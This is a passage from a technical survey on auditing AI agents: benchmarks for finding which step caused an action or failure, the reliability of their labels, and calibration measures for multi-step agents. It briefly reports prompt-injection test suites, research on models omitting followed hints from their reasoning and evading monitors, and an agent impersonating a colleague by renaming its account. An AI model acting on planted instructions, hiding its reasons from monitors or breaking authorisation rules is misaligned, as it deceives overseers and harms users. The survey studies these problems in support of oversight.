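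Newer models do much better, and tools from 2026 find the labelled step in roughly a quarter to half of runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the complete log to Claude Opus 4.6, which found the step in 46.8% of the automatically generated runs and 27.6% of the hand-built ones. Their own method, which tracks whether the agent later repaired each error, reached 48.4% and 22.4%. There are only 58 hand-built runs, so the two methods differ by just three runs on that set. The best combination of tools in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the step 50.0% of the time and the agent 72.3% of the time.

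Attribution is still hard partly because long runs contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or about 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was critical, and the agent later repaired 62% of the remaining 331. An attribution tool therefore has to distinguish the error that caused the failure from several that the agent corrected.

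They also tested the diagnoses by turning each one into advice and running the agent on the same task again. Success improved by 10.8% on average. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful but weaker evidence that they are correct, because sensible advice can help the agent succeed even if it doesn't identify what went wrong the first time.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that end in a plausible but false answer. Of the benchmark's 693 trajectories, 443 contain such an error, and the model being tested must name the step that led to it. Under standard prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read one step at a time, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on tool-use errors, a poor result for auditing agents that work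 mainly through tools.

The benchmark is hard partly because it excludes every run on which four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed. Its scores therefore probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary runs. GPT-5 was also less accurate on longer runs, scoring 40.3% on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

### Finding the source of any action

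The refund would not appear in any of these benchmarks, because the run showed no sign of failure. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built A3Bench for audits of any action, successful or not. It has 1,396 questions about runs in simulated customer service and in AgentDojo, a test suite that exposes agents to hidden malicious instructions. A typical question includes 23 steps before the action, and the labelled source is five steps before it. The researchers tuned their system on 100 questions and tested it on 1,041 others, all about runs by GPT-4.1. The table shows how often their system and the strongest commercial model named the labelled source.

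| The auditor's question | Their system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy did the action rest on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is about four points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%). The differences between rows matter more to an auditor. Sonnet is the better choice for tracing the £38 but the worse one for finding the relevant policy. Both systems do very well on unsafe actions, where the source is often a planted instruction that is easy to spot. The complete chain from source to action is harder to recover, and their system got the intermediate steps exactly right for only 29.8% of questions.

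The system's main gradient method does not always beat older methods. With Qwen3.5-2B as the stand-in model, leave-one-out ranked the right source first 45.2% of the time, against 37.8% for the gradient method. The gradient method did clearly better with the other two stand-in models, but part of its advantage comes from having the auditor's question, which the older methods never received.

Chen, Sun and colleagues released a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories in August 2026 (*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*). The action to explain may be an ordinary step in the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. They tested likelihood gain and leave-one-out by counting how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

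| Action to explain | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out is better overall, but likelihood gain is better on ordinary steps. An auditor who chose a method by its average score would choose the worse one for the most routine kind of audit. Some of the scores also overstate how well both methods work. In 117 of the 409 ordinary cases, the cause came immediately before the action, usually with only the system's instructions before it, and both methods scored 100%. In ordinary cases where something else came between the cause and the action, leave-one-out scored 12.0% and likelihood gain 46.9%. The refund run has such a gap, with two steps between the memory note and the payment.

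### What the labels record

All these accuracies measure agreement with a label, and annotators mark what looks like the source. In the refund run, most readers would probably mark the memory note because it stands out in the record. If the instruction to keep customers happy was enough to produce the refund, they would be wrong, and a tool that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

Replay can show how far labels of this kind depart from the agent's behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failed customer service runs in which success depends only on the final state of a database. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the earliest change that made this impossible. Only 66 of 596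 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent stopped while the right final state was still reachable, and by convention the label marks that point.

That point is usually at the end of the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. They therefore recommend that researchers report how much a tool gains over the best rule based on position alone. By that measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

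People also disagree about which step to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure, from the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. An annotator could reasonably mark the memory note as the origin of the refund and the thought as the decisive step. *DoVer* (2025) re-examines the labels in Who&When and concludes that uncertain labels can confound the scores. In some of the logs it examines, the agents tried several strategies and more than one step might be to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several responsible steps in each run, which seems to fit many failures better.

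Judging a finished attribution is no easier. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified how well an attribution method had explained language models' errors. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 71.4% of one small sample and 50.0% of another. Afterwards they agreed on 88.2%. The discussion aligned their standards but may not have brought either of them closer to the cause of the errors.

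In the newer benchmarks, a language model often drafted the labels. In A3Bench, GPT-5.6 proposed the sources and people checked them. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues report 97.2% agreement between two reviewers who judged the same 109 labels. The reviewers were agreeing on whether a proposed source was right, which is easier than finding the same source without help. Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 246 labels (17.6%), always because another source was also plausible. Without the flagged items in the test set, Liu and colleagues' system scores 70.4% and Sonnet 67.9%, which narrows the gap to 2.5 points.

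A draft label can anchor the people who review it and hide mistakes that language models have in common. Suppose the model that drafts the labels and the model inside the attribution tool both wrongly pick the odd-looking memory note. If a reviewer finds the note plausible and approves the label, the benchmark counts the shared mistake as a success. Liu, Yang and colleagues also gave their annotators suggestions from language models, but the annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues used both human reviewers and a language model to review labels, and had the model repair those that failed. They acknowledge that some trajectories allow other explanations. A benchmark's builders could measure the problem by having people label a sample without seeing the draft labels.

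### Changing the question or the model

Sanity checks of this kind became well known through work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed its attributions again. Some popular methods highlighted nearly the same parts of the image as before. Their output mostly reflected the edges in the image, even though it looked like an explanation of the network.

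Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues ran a similar check on the auditor's question. They kept the trajectory and the action fixed and changed only the question. Their score was the average of one divided by the right source's position in the ranking, so a perfect score is 1. The original question scored 0.671, a vague question about the source of the action scored 0.510, and a question about a different aspect of the action scored 0.355. When they scored this last ranking against the right source for the new question, the score rose to 0.695. The tool's ranking therefore changes to match the question. This was also true when both questions asked where a value came from and only the value differed, although the scores were lower.

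Their method can't pass the corresponding check on the agent's model because it never uses that model. If a different model had produced the same trajectory, every score would be the same. This is a serious problem when the auditor asks what caused this particular model to give a refund, but not when the auditor asks where the £38 first appeared, since the record contains that answer. Leave-one-out avoids the problem only if the auditor computes the scores with the model that acted.

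### The agent's own explanation

An agent's stated reason is also an attribution, because it names a source, and researchers can test it like any other. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

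This is strong evidence because it combines a planted cause with an intervention, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. But its scope is limited, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* reported that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Stated reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a choice that a small nudge can settle, and the refund looks like the second case. The models in the hint experiment are also more than a year old, and current models may mention hints more or less often.

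Omissions are the main danger for tools that rely on the agent's thoughts, such as Amazon's TRACE. TRACE's check against the actual documents should catch a misquotation, but it could easily miss a memory note that the agent never mentions. An auditor should treat a stated reason as a lead to investigate, and should not assume that a source had no effect because the agent didn't mention it.

The auditor can also test the explanation directly. If the agent says the refund policy required the payment, the auditor removes the policy and runs the agent again. If the agent still gives refunds just as often, and no other text in the history repeats the policy, the explanation is probably wrong.

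### Limits of a list of scores

Some problems would remain even with perfect labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) examines methods, including Shapley values, whose scores add up to the total effect and combine linearly across models. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, using these scores to predict how the model would behave if an input changed can be no better than random guessing.

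The theorem concerns models with numerical inputs, but the two memory notes show the same difficulty with text. The table gives the log-probability of the refund for three imaginary agents, starting with the one from the previous section.

| Agent | Neither note | One note | Both notes | Shapley value of each note | Chance of the refund after deleting one note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either note is enough | −5.4 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 1.75 | 13.5% |
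| The notes add up | −5.4 | −3.65 | −1.9 | 1.75 | 2.6% |
| Both notes are necessary | −5.4 | −5.3 | −1.9 | 1.75 | 0.5% |

All three agents start with a 15.0% chance of giving the refund and have the same Shapley values. Deleting one note hardly affects the first agent but nearly always stops the third from giving the refund. An auditor who sees only the two values of 1.75 cannot tell which agent they came from, and a better calculation would not help, because the values are already exact.

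This limit applies fully to agents, and attribution methods disagree about agents too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, likelihood gain and leave-one-out gave different answers partly because they measure different things, so an auditor can't resolve the disagreement by choosing the answer most methods give. But an auditor can test agents directly, in a way that often isn't possible with other models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the user has stated a concrete question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more elaborate attribution methods. The parts of an agent's trajectory can be read and removed, so an auditor can find out what happens without the notes by removing them and running the agent.

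### What an auditor may write

Suppose a tool as accurate as Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues' system names the memory note as the source of the refund. The auditor can then write that an automated tool ranked the note first, and that the tool found the labelled source in about 65% of cases on a published benchmark, but not that the note caused the refund. If the auditor examines 20 refunds this way, the tool will name the wrong source for about seven of them, even if the shop's runs are no harder than the benchmark's, and the auditor won't know which ones.

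The report should give the accuracy for the question the auditor asked, since an accuracy of 86% needs very different wording from one of 37%. It should also say whether the system's three stand-in models agreed. In Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues' tests, all three chose the same source for 38% of questions, and that choice was right 77% of the time. The system was right on 57% of the remaining questions.

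To make a stronger statement, the auditor needs to rerun the agent. If it gives a refund in 17 of 20 runs with the memory notes and in 4 of 20 without any of them, the auditor may report that removing the notes reduced refunds by that amount. This would hold even if the tool were right only a third of the time, because the tool only suggested what to remove. If the rate doesn't fall, the auditor should report that too and test the next candidate. If nobody can rerun the agent, the memory note remains an untested lead.

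Neither result establishes who is to blame. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their traces don't assign responsibility to individuals and should support human judgement in consequential decisions. Some questions are also easier to answer without an attribution score. For example, a text search for the first mention of the £38 is often enough to trace it, unless the agent calculated the amount from other figures.

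## What calibration means for an agent that takes many steps

Attribution leaves open how far to trust the agent's confidence, and testing that takes many decisions with known outcomes. Suppose a shop has records of 100 refund decisions (the figures are invented):

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% |

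The agent is badly overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6.

### Accuracy, discrimination and usefulness

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard definition. Let $c$ be the agent's confidence and let $Y$ be 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the agent uses,

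$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, here 68%. An agent can be accurate but poorly calibrated, for example if it is right 99% of the time but always reports a confidence of 0.6. An agent that is right 10% of the time and always reports 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong too often to be useful.

Discrimination is the ability to give right decisions higher confidence than wrong ones. The refund agent has very little of it, since the decisions it makes with 0.9 confidence are right only slightly more often than those it makes with 0.6 confidence.

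Confidence is useful if acting on it leads to better results. Suppose the shop has time to review 40 of the 100 decisions and picks the 40 with a confidence of 0.6. The reviewers will find 14 of the 32 mistakes, compared with about 13 if they had picked 40 decisions at random. Usefulness also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail when one might open the wrong file and the other might email the wrong person, and only the first mistake is easy to undo.

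### Scoring the 100 decisions

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency. The auditor sorts the $n$ decisions into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ decisions with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and a share $\text{acc}_m$ of them are right, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

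For the refunds this is $0.6 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.60| = 0.14$.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the auditor puts all 100 decisions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.68, and ECE falls to 0.10, because the underconfidence at 0.6 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.9. The choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better, so an auditor who reports ECE should also report the bins.

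The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right decision at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The refunds have a Brier score of 0.242, and the 18 mistakes at 0.9 account for 60% of it. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score only by reporting the probability it believes, which is not true of ECE.

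The Brier score combines calibration with other things, and a decomposition published by Murphy in 1973 separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) includes a short derivation. In a group with confidence $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$, the average squared error is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k)$. If $w_k$ is the share of decisions in group $k$ and $\bar{y}$ is the overall frequency, adding up the groups and rearranging shows that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

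- Reliability is $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good.
- Resolution is $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$. It measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate.
- Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$. It depends only on how often the agent is right.

For the refunds, reliability is 0.025, resolution is 0.0006 and uncertainty is 0.2176, so the Brier score is $0.025 - 0.0006 + 0.2176 = 0.242$. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have a larger resolution term than reliability term. This agent's reliability term is about 40 times its resolution term, so the shop would do better to ignore the agent's confidence and assume 0.68 for every refund.

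AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 68 right and 32 wrong refunds make 2,176 pairs. The right decision has higher confidence in 588 pairs and the same confidence in 1,120, so AUROC is $(588 + 560)/2176 = 0.528$, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

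The table compares the agent with two alternatives. One replaces 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.65, to match the observed frequencies. The other gives 0.68 to every decision.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.242 | 0.528 |
| Corrected to 0.70 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.528 |
| Always 0.68 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.5 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated on these decisions, but it gives good and bad refunds the same probability. Correcting the agent's probabilities fixes their calibration but doesn't change AUROC, because the decisions stay in the same order.

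Lin and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on simulated household tasks. Its confidence in finishing a task had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Fitting a correction to past outcomes reduced calibration error from 0.650 to below 0.001 but raised AUROC only to 0.498. The corrected forecast was nearly constant, at about the average success rate. An auditor who looked only at calibration error would have rated it the best of the four forecasts the researchers compared.

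### From calibrated steps to a calibrated run

A refund takes several steps, and the shop cares about the whole run. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for each. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ succeeds and $c_t$ the agent's confidence in that step. Step-level calibration means that

$$\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p$$

For the run as a whole, let $Y$ be 1 if the run succeeds, $h_t$ the history up to step $t$, and $\hat{R}(h_t)$ the estimate, made at that point, of the probability that the run will succeed. Trajectory-level calibration means that for every $t$ separately, among the runs that get as far as step $t$,

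$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r$$

Multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps can give the wrong probability for the whole run. For 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, the product is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation: every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Under those assumptions, the chance of a successful run drops below one half after 14 steps at 0.95 and after 69 steps at 0.99.

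We can infer little about a run's chance of success from step-level calibration unless we also know how failures are distributed across runs. Suppose an agent's runs have 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and it gives each step a 0.95 chance of success. If every step fails in 5% of runs and none fails in the rest, 95% of runs succeed. If every run instead has exactly one failed step, equally likely to be any of the 20, no run succeeds. The agent is perfectly calibrated at step level in both cases, because each step succeeds 95% of the time.

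There is a product that always works when a run needs every step to succeed. It multiplies the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

$$\Pr(Y = 1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

Step-level calibration doesn't supply these conditional probabilities, because it averages over runs that have already gone wrong as well as runs that haven't.

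Multiplying the success rates of the steps can underestimate the probability of a run without errors, because errors cluster. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of a list of numbers over many turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, except for those that reason before answering. These extra errors lower the average success rate of the steps, but many of them occur in runs that have already failed. Lin and colleagues measured the gap with Qwen3.5-9B on the household tasks. At step 20 the product of the step success rates was 0.490, but the measured probability of no wrong step was 0.622.

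The product is also too low when an agent can retry failed steps. If an agent notices every failed step and gets one independent second attempt, each step succeeds with probability 0.9975 and the 20-step run with probability 0.95. Real recovery seems to help much less. In the same household tasks, the Qwen agent got back to where it had been before its first error in about 60% of the runs that had one, yet only 10% of those runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues explain that recovery used up the limited number of steps.

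The product can also be too high. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate over long runs even when the earlier turns contained no errors, so a success rate measured on short tasks will overstate success on long ones. Multiplying also magnifies any overconfidence in the steps. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the chain.

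Other ways to combine the confidence of each step have the same problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the confidence of the last step, the average over all steps, and the lowest value. For a 20-step run where one step before the last has a confidence of 0.5 and the rest have 0.95, these give 0.95, 0.93 and 0.5, while the product gives 0.19. An auditor can find out which method is most accurate only by comparing its results with the outcomes of whole runs.

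The answer also depends on what counts as a successful step. Usually a step counts as successful if it did its own job, for example if the order lookup returned the right order. It can instead count as successful if the run could still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, but usually nobody can tell during the run whether success is still possible. Naagarajan and Streif could work this out for their customer service runs because success depended only on the final state of a database.

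Trajectory-level calibration has to hold at each step separately because errors at different steps can cancel out. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent answered 300 questions in at most six steps each and estimated at each step the chance that its final answer would be right. Its estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. The calibration error over all steps together was 0.125. Correcting the estimates with a single formula reduced this to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Runs that reach a late step are often the ones going badly, so an operator who uses confidence to decide when to intervene would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

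Discrimination changes over a run too. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on research tasks that required many web searches. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no measure tested exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often dropped one line of search for another, and confidence in an abandoned line reveals little about the final answer.

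### When the outcome is hard to score

All these measures require a verdict of right or wrong for each decision, which the rule that refunds must be reasonable doesn't provide. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 refunds being reasonable, and one manager finds 80 of them reasonable while another finds 60. The agent is calibrated by the first manager's standard and overconfident by the second's, and more data won't settle which manager is right.

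The auditor could instead score the agent's confidence against the share of reviewers who approve, which is measurable. But a confidence of 0.7 could then mean either that reviewers are likely to disagree or that the agent is missing a fact they would all agree on. The difference matters because, as Lin and colleagues note, an agent should respond to ambiguity by asking for clarification, and to missing knowledge by looking something up or passing the case to someone else.

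Disputed verdicts also limit how precise a calibration score can be. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.031 on a set of expert-level questions. A language model judged the answers, and in a sample it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. The 5–10% disagreement is larger than the calibration error, so if the judge's errors mostly go in one direction, the true ECE could be several percentage points higher.

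A right outcome can also come from a bad reason. If the refund agent pays out because its memory links refunds with high scores, and the parcel turns out to be lost, the refund counts as right. If this happened often enough, the agent would look calibrated until the shop changed couriers and fewer parcels went missing. Its confidence would still be 0.9, because it never depended on whether the parcels were lost.

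*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates task completion, which requires only the right final state, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires every action along the way to be authorised. In one example, an agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner, but instead of finding him, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". If it had then obtained the information, it would have completed the task but broken the rules. An auditor can score both outcomes. If an agent made 60 decisions with 0.9 confidence and got 42 right, its confidence was 20 points too high. If 12 of those 42 broke a rule, only 30 of the 60 were both right and compliant, and its confidence in a compliant result was 40 points too high.

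Using a confidence score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the shop sends all 40 decisions made at 0.6 confidence to a person, who corrects the 14 wrong ones. All 40 now end well, so the agent looks far too cautious, even though its judgement hasn't improved. An agent's confidence can also look more justified than it was if the agent tells customers it is 95% sure they will be satisfied and this persuades some of them to give a high score. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators switch off any control that depends on the confidence being tested, or correct for its effect. A shop that can't switch off human review can at least record each decision before review and judge that version.

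Measuring very rare failures takes many decisions. If an agent makes 100 comparable decisions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a stated confidence of 0.999 would take about 3,000 decisions without a mistake. Calibration scores don't help, because an agent that states 0.999 confidence and is right 99% of the time has an ECE of only 0.009, although it fails ten times as often as its stated confidence implies.

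Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones is risky. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Toby Ord discusses two curves fitted to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The curves fit about equally well, but one gives an estimate 20 times longer than the other for the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. For a payment system where one error in a thousand is too many, the auditor may have to report that the data cannot confirm the agent's confidence.

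### One decision and the class it belongs to

Calibration is a property of a set of decisions, so it can't show whether the refund on order 4471 was right. The auditor can only place the refund in a class of similar decisions and report how often those were right, and that rate can depend heavily on which class the auditor chooses.

Suppose that in 40 of the 60 decisions made at 0.9 confidence, the customer had asked for a refund, and the agent was right in 36 of them. In the other 20, nobody had asked, and the agent was right in 6. At that confidence, the agent is perfectly calibrated for refunds that customers request, but it is right only 30% of the time for refunds that nobody requested. The average of 70% is too low for the requested refunds and too high for the unrequested ones, which are the kind of case that prompted the audit.

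A vendor could make the agent look better still by adding easy work. If the records also include 200 replies to questions about order status, each given at 0.9 confidence, and 194 are right, then 236 of the 260 decisions at that confidence, or 91%, are right. The agent's calibration now looks excellent, although its refund decisions are no better.

Pooling can inflate AUROC in the same way. Suppose an agent gives every refund a confidence of 0.6 and every status reply 0.95, and 60 of 100 refunds and 95 of 100 replies are right. AUROC is 0.5 within each group, because every decision in the group gets the same score whether it is right or wrong. Over all 200 decisions it is 0.75, because many of the pairs compare a reply with a refund.

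Differences of this size occur in real tests. In the household tasks of Lin and colleagues, the Qwen agent succeeded 51% of the time overall, but 97% on the easiest type of task and 14% on the hardest. A forecast of 0.51 for every run would be calibrated overall but far too low for the easiest type and far too high for the hardest.

Mixed classes can also mislead researchers about how agents fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord has since concluded from a newer analysis that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves behind this conclusion are compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within each task. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that last longer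 are mostly on easier tasks. The average risk can therefore fall even if the risk within each task is constant.

Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all tasks of a given length. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time. An auditor can likewise rerun the delivery question to learn whether the agent gives a refund every time or only occasionally.

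The auditor should choose the class before looking at the results and define it using only features known when the agent acted. In the six-step question test, runs that ended after exactly three steps were right 77% of the time, while runs that reached the six-step limit were right 13% of the time. A report limited to runs that finished quickly would overstate the agent's accuracy by leaving out many of its failures, and nobody could apply that class to a run still in progress, because its final length isn't known yet. Unfinished runs should therefore count as failures, as they did in that test.

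The cases in a narrower class are more like the disputed decision, but there are fewer of them. With 6 right out of 20, the true success rate for refunds that nobody requested could be from about 12% to 54%, which is still enough to show that 0.9 is too high for that class. If the auditor also requires a late parcel and a price under £50, perhaps three cases will remain, too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate. The refund on order 4471 belongs to all of these classes, and the calibration data don't determine which one the auditor should use.

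## Producing confidence estimates and measuring the auditor's own errors

The 0.9 that the refund agent attaches to a decision can come from several places, and they differ in how well they predict success.

### Where an agent's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to add a line to the prompt asking the agent for a percentage, which works with any model. But the reply is ordinary generated text, and nothing ensures that the percentage matches how often the agent is right. In tests described below, a small model wrote exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 household tasks.

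An auditor with access to token probabilities can also estimate confidence by averaging them over the final answer or the whole run. A high average means that the wording was predictable to the model, but the decision can still be wrong. Once the refund agent has written that a refund should satisfy the customer, the tokens of the refund call have probabilities close to 1, even if the refund is a bad idea.

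The auditor can also run the agent several times on the same request and measure agreement. If 8 of 10 runs end in a refund, agreement is 0.8. The auditor should compare outcomes rather than wordings, because two differently phrased replies can amount to the same decision. Repeated runs reveal decisions that depend on chance, but not mistakes that the agent makes every time. An agent whose memory favours refunds could wrongly give one in all ten runs. Lin and colleagues describe agreement methods in their survey of the field but do not test them on agents.

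None of these methods uses a record of how earlier runs turned out. A developer who has one can use it to train a separate predictor, or to train the agent to give better confidence estimates.

### A predictor trained on finished runs

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, is a separate predictor. It reads the log-probabilities of every token in a finished run and reduces them to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the start and end, or how long the run is. A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers $x$ into a probability of success,

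$$c = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes. A reduced version drops the features that add little.

The researchers tested it on eight sets of 165 to 500 tasks and scored it only on runs it had not been trained on. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability of the last step. The researchers had rescaled the token probabilities with one constant fitted to past outcomes.

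| Tasks | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Stated | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | Trained predictor | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | Stated | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | Trained predictor | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
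| Expert-level questions (HLE) | Stated | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | Trained predictor | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On the factual questions, rescaling by a single constant accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration, and the 48 features mainly help to rank the runs. The expert-level questions have the best calibration error but the worst ranking, so the predictor may have learned little more than that the agent usually fails. A forecaster who always said 10% about an agent that was right 10% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.09 without distinguishing between runs.

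How well a predictor transfers depends on the new tasks. One trained on the factual questions did slightly better on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, than one trained on HotpotQA itself (ECE 0.070 against 0.082). On graduate science questions its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a predictor trained on those questions. The clearest failure was a predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested on the expert-level ones. It ranked runs by their chance of success as well as a directly trained predictor did (AUROC 0.645), but its ECE was 0.504, so its probabilities were too far from the actual success rates to be useful.

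Zhang and colleagues also trained one predictor on seven of the task sets and applied it to GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants. Its ECE was better than that of a predictor trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by answering 0.5 every time, so a shop could not use it to decide which individual runs to trust.

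The method improved calibration on the factual questions for all six models tested, including GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models. Newer models have since replaced these, and the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't supply. Its performance on the strongest models of October 2026 is therefore unknown.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

A confidence estimate is useful only if it is more accurate than a simpler method. Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated chances of success with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. They fitted this forecast to past runs, whereas the agents had no such training.

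On 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B ranked its runs slightly better than the step counter did, with an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562. The step counter was better calibrated, with an error of 0.046 against 0.125. Neither difference remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

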